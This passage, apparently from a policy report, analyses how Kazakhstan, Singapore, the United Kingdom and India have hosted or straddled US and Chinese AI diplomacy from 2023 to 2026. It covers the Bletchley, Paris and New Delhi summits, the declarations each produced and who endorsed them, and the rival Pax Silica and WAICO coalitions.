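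This follows Kazakhstan's long-standing policy, which its officials call *multi-vector*, of keeping practical relations with competing powers without aligning exclusively with any. The country also has unusual bargaining power. According to The Times of Central Asia, it mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. Steptoe's *Central Asia's Growing Role In US Critical Minerals Strategy* (2026) reports that it has 95% of the world's chromium reserves and substantial copper, lithium and rare earths.

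Expelling Kazakhstan would therefore hurt Washington too. In October, two months after the leaked draft, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, met the Kazakh foreign minister in Samarkand and reaffirmed American interest in cooperating on digital infrastructure, energy and natural resources, according to *Foreign media on Kazakhstan*, a summary from the Kazakh state news agency Qazinform. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica to get this kind of partnership.

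In November, two American state lenders dropped plans to finance a Kazakh tungsten mine, for which they had mentioned up to $1.6 billion between them. Berliner Zeitung's *Wolframmine in Kasachstan* ("Tungsten mine in Kazakhstan") reports that they had doubts about the project's viability and concerns about geopolitical risks in the country. The project had not passed the first of one lender's four review stages, and the report does not connect the decision to WAICO. Without better evidence, the withdrawal should not be counted as punishment, but it does show that the investment Kazakhstan hoped for is uncertain.

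Kazakhstan's double membership has so far earned it mostly attention and promises, with no visible downside, but has not yet brought Americans and Chinese together. Tokayev has offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana, according to The Times of Central Asia, but China would be the only one of the two rivals there unless the United States accepted an invitation.

### Four responses open to a host

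Joining both coalitions has worked for one country, Kazakhstan, over five months. But Kazakhstan joined before the draft letter became public, and it supplies a quarter of America's reactor fuel, as few other potential hosts do. A state that joined its second coalition now would be making a more deliberate choice, and American officials would probably treat it that way.

A host could also join neither coalition. This avoids the charge of divided loyalty but does not guarantee access to American technology. Thailand, where American and Chinese experts met for talks on AI in May 2024, belonged to neither coalition when WAICO was founded, yet it is one of the five countries on the chip rule's list. Switzerland is not on the list. Washington seems to have based the list on where it thinks smugglers and Chinese customers get their computing power. A host can ease that concern by checking its own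 data centres.

Singapore comes closest to dividing its ties by subject. It works with the United States on supply chains and with both the United States and China on rules for AI. Its digital agency, IMDA, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have compared their AI governance frameworks point by point, so a company that meets one can see what the other adds. Singapore has done the same with the American standards agency's framework for managing AI risk. Neither the United States nor China has publicly objected to this work. Keeping subjects separate becomes harder when they overlap. For example, scientists may design a test of a model's hacking ability as safety research, while officials may treat the results as a matter of national security.

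Working through the United Nations removes the membership question, because both rivals already belong. Teo told Parliament that Singapore started a digital programme in 2022 for the Forum of Small States, a UN grouping of 108 countries, and that in 2026 she became a founding member of an AI commission under the UN's telecommunications agency, which also has American and Chinese representatives. But the UN cannot supply chips or investment, and Washington is wary of giving it authority over AI. Beijing also uses the UN to promote its own position. In July 2026 it submitted a paper to a UN meeting on digital security in New York, arguing that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths.

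A host can combine these approaches, as Singapore does. Malaysia took a different path but faces much the same problem. It joined WAICO at the start and has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that when the chip rule came, Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply with it.

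## How the United Kingdom moved from inviting China towards Washington

Unlike Singapore or Kazakhstan, the United Kingdom has been a military ally of the United States since NATO began in 1949. It still got both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing a summit declaration that China signed. By the end of that year it had signed a technology agreement with Washington and the founding declaration of Pax Silica.

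### The decision to invite China

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. The government at first suggested that it would invite only "like-minded" countries, according to Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an AI investment firm that opposed inviting China. American and EU officials also preferred to leave China out, according to Politico's *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China's invitation to AI summit*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Nikkei, reported that Japan thought it was too early to include China because the G7 group of rich democracies had not yet agreed its own position on AI.

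The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed China's invitation to the AI summit on 19 September. At the time, British politicians were arguing over the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023). The technology minister Scully (2023) gave the official reason for the invitation in *China*, a written answer to Parliament on 17 October, arguing that the government could not keep the public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations.

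Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him asking him to reconsider inviting China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. In the passages The Independent quoted, she argued that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. She also pointed out that Britain was already removing the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network on security grounds. Her point about compliance would have been stronger if Britain had been planning a treaty, but the text China eventually signed contained no obligation specific enough to break.

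The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, answered the security objection by saying that the summit would discuss safety and not new AI technology, which Britain "would not want to share with anybody but our allies" (City AM's *UK minister*). The White House dropped any open objection, and its spokesperson Adrienne Watson said the United States was "fine" with China attending. Beijing had accepted the invitation, but Sunak said on 26 October that he could not be 100% certain the Chinese would come (LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, 2023).

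### What China signed and what it did not join

Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, attended the AI Safety Summit. On 1 November 2023, the 28 countries there, including China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration, which Sunak called the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that some people had said Britain should not invite China and others that China would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong".

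The next day he chaired a smaller meeting, where a group of governments agreed to work with AI companies on testing new models before release. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea among the signatories, along with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The agreement was not legally binding, and China did not sign it.

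That day, Reuters reported that China's representatives were not included in the second day's talks, but China's science ministry said the next day that Wu had attended the ministerial meeting. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had left him off its list of participants and that he did not appear in the official handshakes or group photograph.

Britain gave no reason, but Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* mentions several possible ones. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said China might not be suited to sessions where like-minded countries worked together. Wu was also junior to the others in the room. A photograph with him in it would have spoiled the impression of a united front, since China did not back the testing agreement. The Chinese ministry declined to explain why China had not backed it.

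Britain included China fully in the declaration but partly concealed its participation in the meeting about testing. This probably helped Sunak with his own party, but it gave Beijing less standing than the other guests, and Beijing evidently minded enough to put Wu's attendance on the record.

The testing agreement shows that Britain already kept its closest technical work for its allies while it was hosting both camps. The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to do the testing, signed the agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024. In January 2025, after the subject came up in a debate on economic talks with China, a Treasury minister wrote to a member of the House of Lords to summarise Britain's international work on AI. The letter, *FST letter on AI governance* (Livermore, 2025), mentioned the American agreement, links with other safety institutes, the G7, the G20,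 the United Nations and a European human rights convention on AI, but no arrangement with China.

### Paris, a new name and closer ties with Washington

Britain helped lead one more AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sunak co-chaired the online leaders' session with South Korea's president, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the ministers' statement. In July the Labour Party won a general election and Keir Starmer became prime minister.

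France hosted the next summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The final statement covered the use of AI for sustainable development and narrowing digital divides, as well as safety (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reports that China and 57 other countries signed it, along with the European Union and the African Union. The United States and Britain did not sign it.

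The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

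Vice-President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation and too much worry about safety, so the text was too restrictive in spirit for Washington, whereas London had found it too weak on security. The British objection would have been more convincing if the government had publicly proposed the missing wording. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street denied a link with the American decision.

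On 14 February, three days after the refusal, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Much of the work on these risks was already the institute's main work, but at Bletchley Park Sunak had listed bias among the harms of AI.

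During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. They promised to develop AI policies that favour innovation and to have their AI institutes work together. Progress has been slow. Newspapers reported in December that Washington had suspended work on the deal because of trade disputes, and in July 2026 the industry association techUK (2026) was still describing discussions on "developing" it. Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 and the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology in November 2026.

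### Contacts with Beijing that continued

Britain kept talking to China about AI despite this. In October 2024 the foreign secretary, David Lammy, named the safe use of AI as an area for cooperation when he met Wang Yi in Beijing, according to the *Readout* from the British foreign ministry (FCDO). On 13 February 2025, two days after the Paris summit ended, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025). Wang was in London that day for an annual dialogue with Lammy, and CGTN listed AI first among the results in its headline, *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025).

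In March 2025 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that British officials had kept in regular contact with their Chinese counterparts on AI safety since Bletchley (West, 2025, *China*). China's ambassador in London said Britain also took part in a meeting on AI training for developing countries that China hosted in early May (quoted in China Daily, 2025).

On 20 May 2025 Britain and China held a formal AI dialogue in Beijing. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, chaired it with Chris Jones, a director at the Foreign Office. Four Chinese economic, science and internet bodies took part, along with the British technology and business departments and the Cabinet Office. Beijing had made a different choice for its talks with the United States in Geneva a year earlier, when a diplomat who handled American relations led its delegation.

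The AI dialogue between China and the UK had modest results. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the two countries agreed to keep in touch on global AI governance, carry out a UN agreement on digital technology and help developing countries. The Chinese account does not mention testing models or reporting incidents.

A second round may have taken place in Beijing on 20 May 2026, exactly a year after the first. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reported the meeting, with the same two chairs and the same agencies. These similarities suggest that MLex may have repeated an old announcement, but the article gives Jones a different title and correctly calls the day a Wednesday, which it was in 2026 but not in 2025. Without a statement from either government, it is hard to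 be sure.

In ministers' dealings with China, trade mattered more than AI. Peter Kyle, who had been technology secretary when Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, went to Beijing as business secretary in September 2025. The UK government said he was seeking deals worth over £1 billion. In November the science minister, Patrick Vallance, co-chaired talks there on scientific research (UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025)). Before the meeting, The London Weekly's *UK seeks targeted science partnerships with China amid security caution* listed climate, astronomy, health and farming as the expected subjects, but not AI.

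Starmer brought representatives of nearly 60 businesses and cultural organisations to Beijing in January 2026. Neither the UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026) nor its account of his meeting with Premier Li Qiang mentions AI. Both are short, so the leaders may have discussed AI anyway.

AI came up again in June, when the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, visited Shenzhen after talks with Wang. She pressed for international standards and cooperation on AI safety, according to the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India*. Birbeck (2026), in *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit*, reported that she gave growing cooperation on technology and AI as a main reason for the trip. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister later in 2026, asked for a call with Xi soon after taking office, and *Xi and Burnham*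 (2026) lists technology among the two countries' shared interests.

Britain also continued to support the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The British institute provides the report's secretariat. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University have been among its senior advisers, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has sat on its panel of experts from participating countries. The report may be the most useful surviving result of the summit, because Chinese and Western scientists review the same evidence every year regardless of what their governments sign.

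### Three explanations and the dates

Britain may have moved towards Washington because of American pressure, the aims of its new government, or the fact that other countries took over hosting the summits. The dates help to distinguish between these explanations.

| Step | Date | Prime minister | US president | Current or next summit host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's invitation confirmed | 19 September 2023 | Sunak | Biden | United Kingdom |
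| Testing agreement without China | 2 November 2023 | Sunak | Biden | United Kingdom |
| British and American institutes agree to cooperate | April 2024 | Sunak | Biden | South Korea, with Britain |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | 13 January 2025 | Starmer | Biden | France |
| Refusal to sign in Paris | 11 February 2025 | Starmer | Trump | France |
| Institute renamed | 14 February 2025 | Starmer | Trump | India |
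| AI dialogue with China | 20 May 2025 | Starmer | Trump | India |
| Technology Prosperity Deal | September 2025 | Starmer | Trump | India |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Starmer | Trump | India |

*American pressure* fits Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration best. Britain refused three weeks after Trump took office, on the same day as the United States, although the British government said it agreed with most of the text. Figueiredo and Hersey mention speculation at the time that London wanted to side with Washington. The technology deal and Pax Silica followed within ten months. In 2023, by contrast, Britain invited China although American officials would have preferred that it didn't, and Washington accepted the decision.

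But no public document shows that Washington asked Britain to refuse. "Pressure" may also be the wrong word for a government that wanted American investment and offered a favour without being asked. If Britain had been under pressure to keep away from China on AI, it would have been odd to hold the dialogue of May 2025. Washington did not publicly object to that meeting.

The change of emphasis seems to have come more from the new government's own aims than from copying Washington. Starmer's ministers published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is about using AI for growth, a week before Trump's inauguration. After the Paris summit, BusinessCloud wrote that Labour had dropped the Conservatives' cautious approach. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute before Washington renamed its own in June 2025, so British officials cannot have copied that change, though they may have guessed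 what the Trump administration would like to hear.

Unlike American pressure, the search for growth also explains the visits to Beijing, but it is a poor explanation for the refusal to sign the Paris summit statement. A government can pursue growth and still sign a non-binding statement, as France did while using the same summit to attract investors. The close technical work with the United States also began under Sunak, before Labour took office.

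Britain stopped inviting China to AI summits because the hosts changed, and Britain hosted none after May 2024. In a December 2024 answer published by Alton, a member of the House of Lords, a minister said that attendance at future AI safety summits was a matter for each host. The minister gave that answer two months before the Paris summit and a year before Pax Silica. France and India would have drawn up the guest lists for their summits even if Britain had signed everything in Paris.

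Britain could still have acted as a convener after losing the summits. Singapore, which was not due to host a summit either, brought American and Chinese scientists together in April 2025. Britain had its institute's expertise and its experience from Bletchley, but its government chose not to hold a similar meeting.

The change of hosts therefore probably ended Britain's role as a convener, and Labour's priorities made ministers less interested in finding a new one. The most likely reason Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration is that it wanted to please Washington, but the evidence is mostly the timing. Cabinet papers or American diplomatic messages from January and February 2025 would show how much this mattered.

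### What Britain lost

The Chinese scientists Yao and Zhang were among those who signed the joint text of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in London in April 2026, four months after Britain joined Pax Silica. But a private group convened that meeting, as it had the one at Ditchley Park in 2023, so it shows only that Chinese scientists are still willing to travel to Britain.

There is no clear public record of Chinese officials attending a multilateral AI safety meeting held by the British government since the Bletchley summit. This is weak evidence of a boycott, because Britain has held no comparable summit and governments rarely disclose declined invitations. If Britain had held one in 2026 and Beijing had sent a junior diplomat instead of a vice-minister, the decline in Chinese engagement would be easier to measure.

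Other countries have taken over Britain's role as convener. Singapore now convenes the scientists, and Switzerland will convene the 2027 summit. Tanner and colleagues describe meetings in summer 2026, including a G7 summit in France to which the hosts invited AI executives. Britain takes part in some of these meetings, but it no longer decides who attends each one.

Britain's reputation is harder to assess. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised the refusal within hours in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Beijing reacted more mildly, and Wang did not cancel his trip to London that week. China's sharpest known criticism came on 4 November 2026, after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that China was highly likely to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said such claims would "damage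 the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026).

Mao was complaining about an intelligence assessment, not about Pax Silica or the Paris declaration. Britain had also accused China of spying before Bletchley, and Wu still attended. But the complaint does show a difficulty for a US ally that invites China to talks while its own agencies publish warnings about China. When British experts propose a test for hacking ability, a Chinese official can now ask whether the results will appear in the next warning.

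### When an ally can convene both rivals

Britain convened both rivals in 2023 despite its alliance with the United States, but several things made this easier. Washington accepted the guest list. Berry's distinction between safety and new technology let ministers claim that they were conceding nothing. The declaration committed its signatories to little, and the testing agreement, which China might have found hardest to accept, was a separate text that it did not have to sign. Biden and Xi were also about to meet at Woodside, two weeks after the British summit, so it would have been awkward for China to turn down Britain's invitation.

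Washington's consent was probably the most important of these, but it did not require an American signature. France, also a NATO member, hosted Vance and a Chinese vice-premier in Paris and got China to sign the summit statement, though the United States refused. An ally can therefore convene both camps even when Washington dislikes the text, provided it is willing to disagree with Washington in public, as Britain was not in February 2025.

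That willingness matters to Beijing as well, because Chinese officials negotiating over a British draft need some reason to think London will keep its wording if the White House objects. The scientists who met in London in 2026 did not face this problem, because their text needed no government's approval. Britain has not tried to get Washington and Beijing to sign a British text since Bletchley, so nobody knows whether Beijing would send a vice-minister again.

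## India as a non-aligned host

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and China sent a vice-minister. India is a huge country with its own AI ambitions and a dispute with China, which sets it apart from a small neutral state like Switzerland. Unlike Britain, it is not an American treaty ally.

India can offer visitors customers as well as the convenience and discretion that Switzerland and Singapore mostly offer. Kratsios (2026), President Trump's science adviser and the leader of the American delegation, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use leading American AI services log on from outside the United States. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, argues that India's engineers, data and market make it indispensable to Washington, and that no other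 partner can offer India as much computing power as the United States can. Google plans to invest $15 billion in an AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam.

India also claims to speak for developing countries. Its officials stressed that this was the first summit in the series held in the Global South and that India could act as a bridge, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). This role mainly connects rich countries with poorer ones. Many participants hoped the summit would keep a few American and Chinese companies from taking most of AI's benefits, Fortune (2026) reported. A country that leads such an effort is competing with the United States and China as well as bringing them together.

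India's relations with China are also worse than those of any other host in the series. At least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died in a 2020 clash on the countries' disputed border, and India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. By the time of the summit, relations were improving. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that India's consul general in Shanghai saw "growing positive momentum" after Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China in August 2025.

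### Who came to New Delhi

In December 2025 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, confirmed that India had formally invited China to its AI summit. He expected more than 50 heads of state, according to Global Times (2025). At least 20 heads of state and government came, according to *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), an NBC News article. About 300,000 people attended. Brookings called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Attendees told NBC that it was open to far more people than earlier summits but drew fewer of the government and business leaders who make policy.

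Kratsios brought two under-secretaries, Jacob Helberg from the State Department and William Kimmitt from the Commerce Department, along with the American ambassador, Sergio Gor (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led China's delegation. China had sent an official of the same rank to Bletchley. Both countries had sent more senior people to Paris the year before.

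Chen spoke at the plenary session on 19 February, and other Chinese officials took part in the side events. But the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, and one participant found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Both accounts could be true if Beijing sent officials while most Chinese engineers and executives stayed home for the holiday.

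### How the agenda moved from safety to access

The organisers divided the summit's work into seven themes, which they called *chakras*: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Only the trustworthy AI theme was close to the subject of the Bletchley summit. Working groups prepared each theme in advance. Singapore, India and Canada chaired the science group, according to MDDI, and it produced a plan for an online network of research institutions. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University was the Chinese expert in the group on energy and resilience. He also made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents, according to I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua institute where he works.

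Both rivals had reasons to welcome this agenda. Kratsios approved of the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", though he suspected it was mostly cosmetic. He said focusing on "speculative risks" protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. Chen talked about helping developing countries build AI skills, the subject of a UN resolution China had sponsored, but he also said countries had to deal with AI's risks together.

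Scientists still discussed safety in New Delhi, mostly outside the government sessions. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report. The non-profit AI Safety Connect and Brookings co-hosted an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety. Wang Jingyu, a Tsinghua researcher in the Chinese delegation, attended the event and also met experts from Oxford.

### What the declaration contains

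Most of the New Delhi declaration is a list of voluntary projects. They include a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of technical tools and tests. The full text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The governments "take note of" most of these projects, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without committing to it.

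The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text. In the closest passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy. On possible dangers, they agreed only that it is important to understand "potential security aspects" better. They did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, and did not ask anyone to test a model before releasing it.

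Negotiators had settled the declaration's wording before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, matches the final text except for small corrections and the missing list of countries. Fortune reported that the declaration was due on Friday 20 February but came out late on Saturday. Since the wording had barely changed, the organisers may have spent the extra day collecting endorsements.

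### Counting the endorsements

On 21 February India announced 88 endorsements. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said they came from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

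The embassy's list has 89 names: 87 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Adding Costa Rica and Guatemala gives 89 states and two organisations, which matches the official total of 91.

The United States and China both endorsed the text, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Twelve African states endorsed it, compared with three at Bletchley. Pakistan, South Africa and Malaysia did not, although all three helped to found WAICO five months later.

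| Summit text | States | United States | China | Britain | Most specific point on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advanced models could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Yes | Governments should identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | No | AI should be safe and trustworthy |
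| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security aspects need more study |

### Joining Pax Silica during the summit

India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February, the day after Chen's speech and the day before India published a text that China had endorsed. Krishnan, Gor and Helberg signed it at an event alongside the summit, according to Gulf Today (2026). The Wire reported that they also signed a bilateral statement, the India–US AI Opportunity Partnership, in which both countries promised rules that favour innovation and let the private sector lead.

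| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 January | Krishnan welcomes the invitation to join Pax Silica |
| 6 February | Ajey Lele, of a New Delhi defence institute, writes that India is expected to join by the end of the month |
| 10 February | The declaration's wording is nearly final |
| 12 February | A minister tells parliament that "strategic autonomy" is an important part of India's foreign policy |
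| 19 February | Leaders, Kratsios and Chen attend the summit |
| 20 February | India signs the Pax Silica declaration |
| 21 February | India publishes the New Delhi declaration |

Lele (2026) was relaying press reports, so Beijing had at least two weeks' notice that India would join Pax Silica and still endorsed the declaration. India's decision therefore did not prevent it from getting Chinese support for a very mild text, but that support is little evidence of whether China would accept Indian drafting on chips or model testing.

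India had several reasons to join Pax Silica. The computing power it offers its developers comes from Nvidia and Google chips, and it wanted a more secure supply of them. The Biden administration's short-lived chip rule would have limited India's purchases as well as Switzerland's. India was also negotiating with the United States over tariffs. Earlier in February the two countries had announced the framework of a trade deal, and Washington had removed a 25% tariff it had imposed over India's purchases of Russian oil. The documents do not show that joining Pax Silica was a condition of the deal.

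Indian officials now talk more about *strategic autonomy*, meaning freedom to decide each question in the national interest, than about non-alignment. On this view, India can join an American coalition and remain independent if it joins by choice and can still work with others. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told parliament on 12 February that an "overarching national interest" guided India's foreign policy (Kashmir Images, 2026). India's foreign ministry called the signing of the Pax Silica Declaration a milestone in relations with the United States (News On AIR, *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone*, 2026). In January, Krishnan had presented the invitation to join Pax Silica as a sign of trust and said that India wanted to avoid depending on a single chip supplier (New Kerala, *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica*).

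Kratsios used the same language when he told the summit that countries could have "strategic autonomy" by running American technology under their own control. But a buyer can own its data centre and still depend on the seller for the next generation of chips.

In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. He argues that if India excluded Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. In September, Khan (2026) quoted former Indian diplomat Syed Akbaruddin as saying that shifting from China to the United States was "not an Indian goal".

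Critics in India were less convinced. Bhushan, a columnist for The Asian Age, wrote that others would see the signature as a definite geopolitical choice, and that this could complicate India's role among developing countries. He also asked what would happen to India's supplies if Washington sanctioned the country. In March the opposition politician Digvijaya Singh challenged the government in parliament over "digital colonialism", Asianet Newsable reported. In November India also signed the American-led declaration on protecting AI technology, which supports Bhushan's view of how others see its choices.

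### Staying out of WAICO while chairing BRICS

India was not among WAICO's founders in July, according to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026). It had evidently not joined by late October, when only Kazakhstan was known to belong to both coalitions.

India had been more welcoming a year earlier. Before Modi's visit to China in August 2025, Indian officials were open to a regional declaration that welcomed the planned organisation without committing India to join, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*. An unnamed official called India's response "calibrated".

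India does not seem to have given a detailed public reason for staying out of WAICO. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments. Pakistan's membership probably also made joining less attractive. In May 2026, India criticised China over reports that it had supported Pakistan during the India-Pakistan fighting a year earlier (MyInd's *India sends sharp message to China and Pakistan* (2026)). India and China continued to talk, however, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists a meeting between their foreign ministers on 22 July, six days after WAICO's founding.

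In 2026 India also chaired BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa that has since added members such as Indonesia. In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, BRICS leaders called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. India was due to host the 2026 leaders' summit in September, but it is unclear whether the leaders agreed on anything new about AI there.

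The BRICS chair sets the agenda but needs the other members' agreement. Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa and Indonesia had all just helped to found WAICO, so India would have struggled to get BRICS to back a rival plan. Backing WAICO as chair would also have been awkward for India, because it belonged to Pax Silica. The Week doubted that India could have much influence on AI within BRICS while it stayed outside WAICO.

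### Did India trade safety for signatures?

India's supporters can point out that its declaration had three times as many signatories as Bletchley's and 31 more than Paris's, and that it brought back the United States. Brookings thought the American endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though Kratsios told the same summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". There is no sign that the declaration influenced Washington's decision to join the UN's July AI dialogue in Geneva, which Kratsios had accused of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and Washington could easily have taken part anyway.

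The opposing view is that India got both the United States and China to sign by leaving out language that they, and above all the United States, might have refused to accept. The New Delhi text fits this view well, since it contains nothing comparable to the agreement at Bletchley that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. China had already signed texts mentioning safety at Bletchley and in Paris, so India did not need the omission to win it over, and if India left safety out to please one of the two, it was the United States.

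Britain endorsed the New Delhi text even though it omits the hard questions of national security that Britain had found lacking in the Paris text. The clearest difference is that the United States, which did not endorse the Paris text, endorsed this one.

However, the trade was smaller than it sounds, because the earlier summit declarations were not binding. India gave up a shared acknowledgement of danger but no obligations. Safety wording may not have been the reason Washington did not sign in Paris. The Trump administration also objects to international institutions and regulation, and the New Delhi text refers to national sovereignty and voluntary measures and gives no new body any power.

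India may not have removed anything from the declaration. Its government wanted a summit about access and development from the start, and many developing countries worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. An early draft could settle this. If it contained a passage on severe risks that was gone by 10 February, India or another government cut it. Otherwise, India wrote about its own priorities, and Washington found little to object to.

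The 2026 meetings that went further on safety, in London and Singapore, were smaller, and neither text needed the approval of 89 governments.

### Compared with India's older diplomacy

India used to be more willing to press the great powers on dangerous technology. In a 1946 broadcast Jawaharlal Nehru, soon to be the country's first prime minister, said India would keep away from the power politics of rival groups. In April 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, he asked parliament to support a "standstill agreement" on nuclear explosions. India was one of the eight non-aligned states that proposed a compromise on a test ban in 1962. In both 1954 and 1962 it asked the powers to accept a limit, which the New Delhi declaration did not do.

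India had less to lose in 1954, because it did not depend on American or Soviet bombs as its companies now depend on American chips. But it was not always equally distant from the two camps. In 1971 it signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, in which Moscow stated its respect for India's policy of non-alignment. The argument that India can keep its independence within a close partnership is therefore more than 50 years old. Indian diplomats still disagree about which terms to use for this position. In a collection from NatStrat, a New Delhi research centre, the former foreign secretary Kanwal Sibal titled his essay "Strategic Autonomy is a Defensive Terminology".

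### What Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates inherit

The summit hosts that follow India will inherit a declaration with 91 endorsers and proof that Washington will sign a summit text if it is voluntary and creates no new authority. They will also inherit the charter, the Trusted AI Commons and the science network. The declaration gives none of these three a budget or a deadline, so the next hosts will have to check which are still operating.

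Switzerland has made "safe" use of AI one of its priorities for 2027, reviving a word the New Delhi text avoided. If it proposes thresholds for dangerous abilities, the United States may not sign, or China may not, as happened in Seoul. Reusing the New Delhi wording could keep both signatures, but governments would still have no agreed description of the dangers. Switzerland could avoid that choice by publishing a short general declaration alongside a stricter text for willing countries, as Britain did in 2023, though China might again stay out of the stricter one.

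The position of the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, is closer to India's than to Switzerland's. It signed the Pax Silica declaration before India did, and Bhandari notes that it also works with China on its AI capacity.

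## When Washington and Beijing meet without a third-country host

While Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates prepare the next global summits, Presidents Trump and Xi have discussed AI without a third-country host. They met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen.

### Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen

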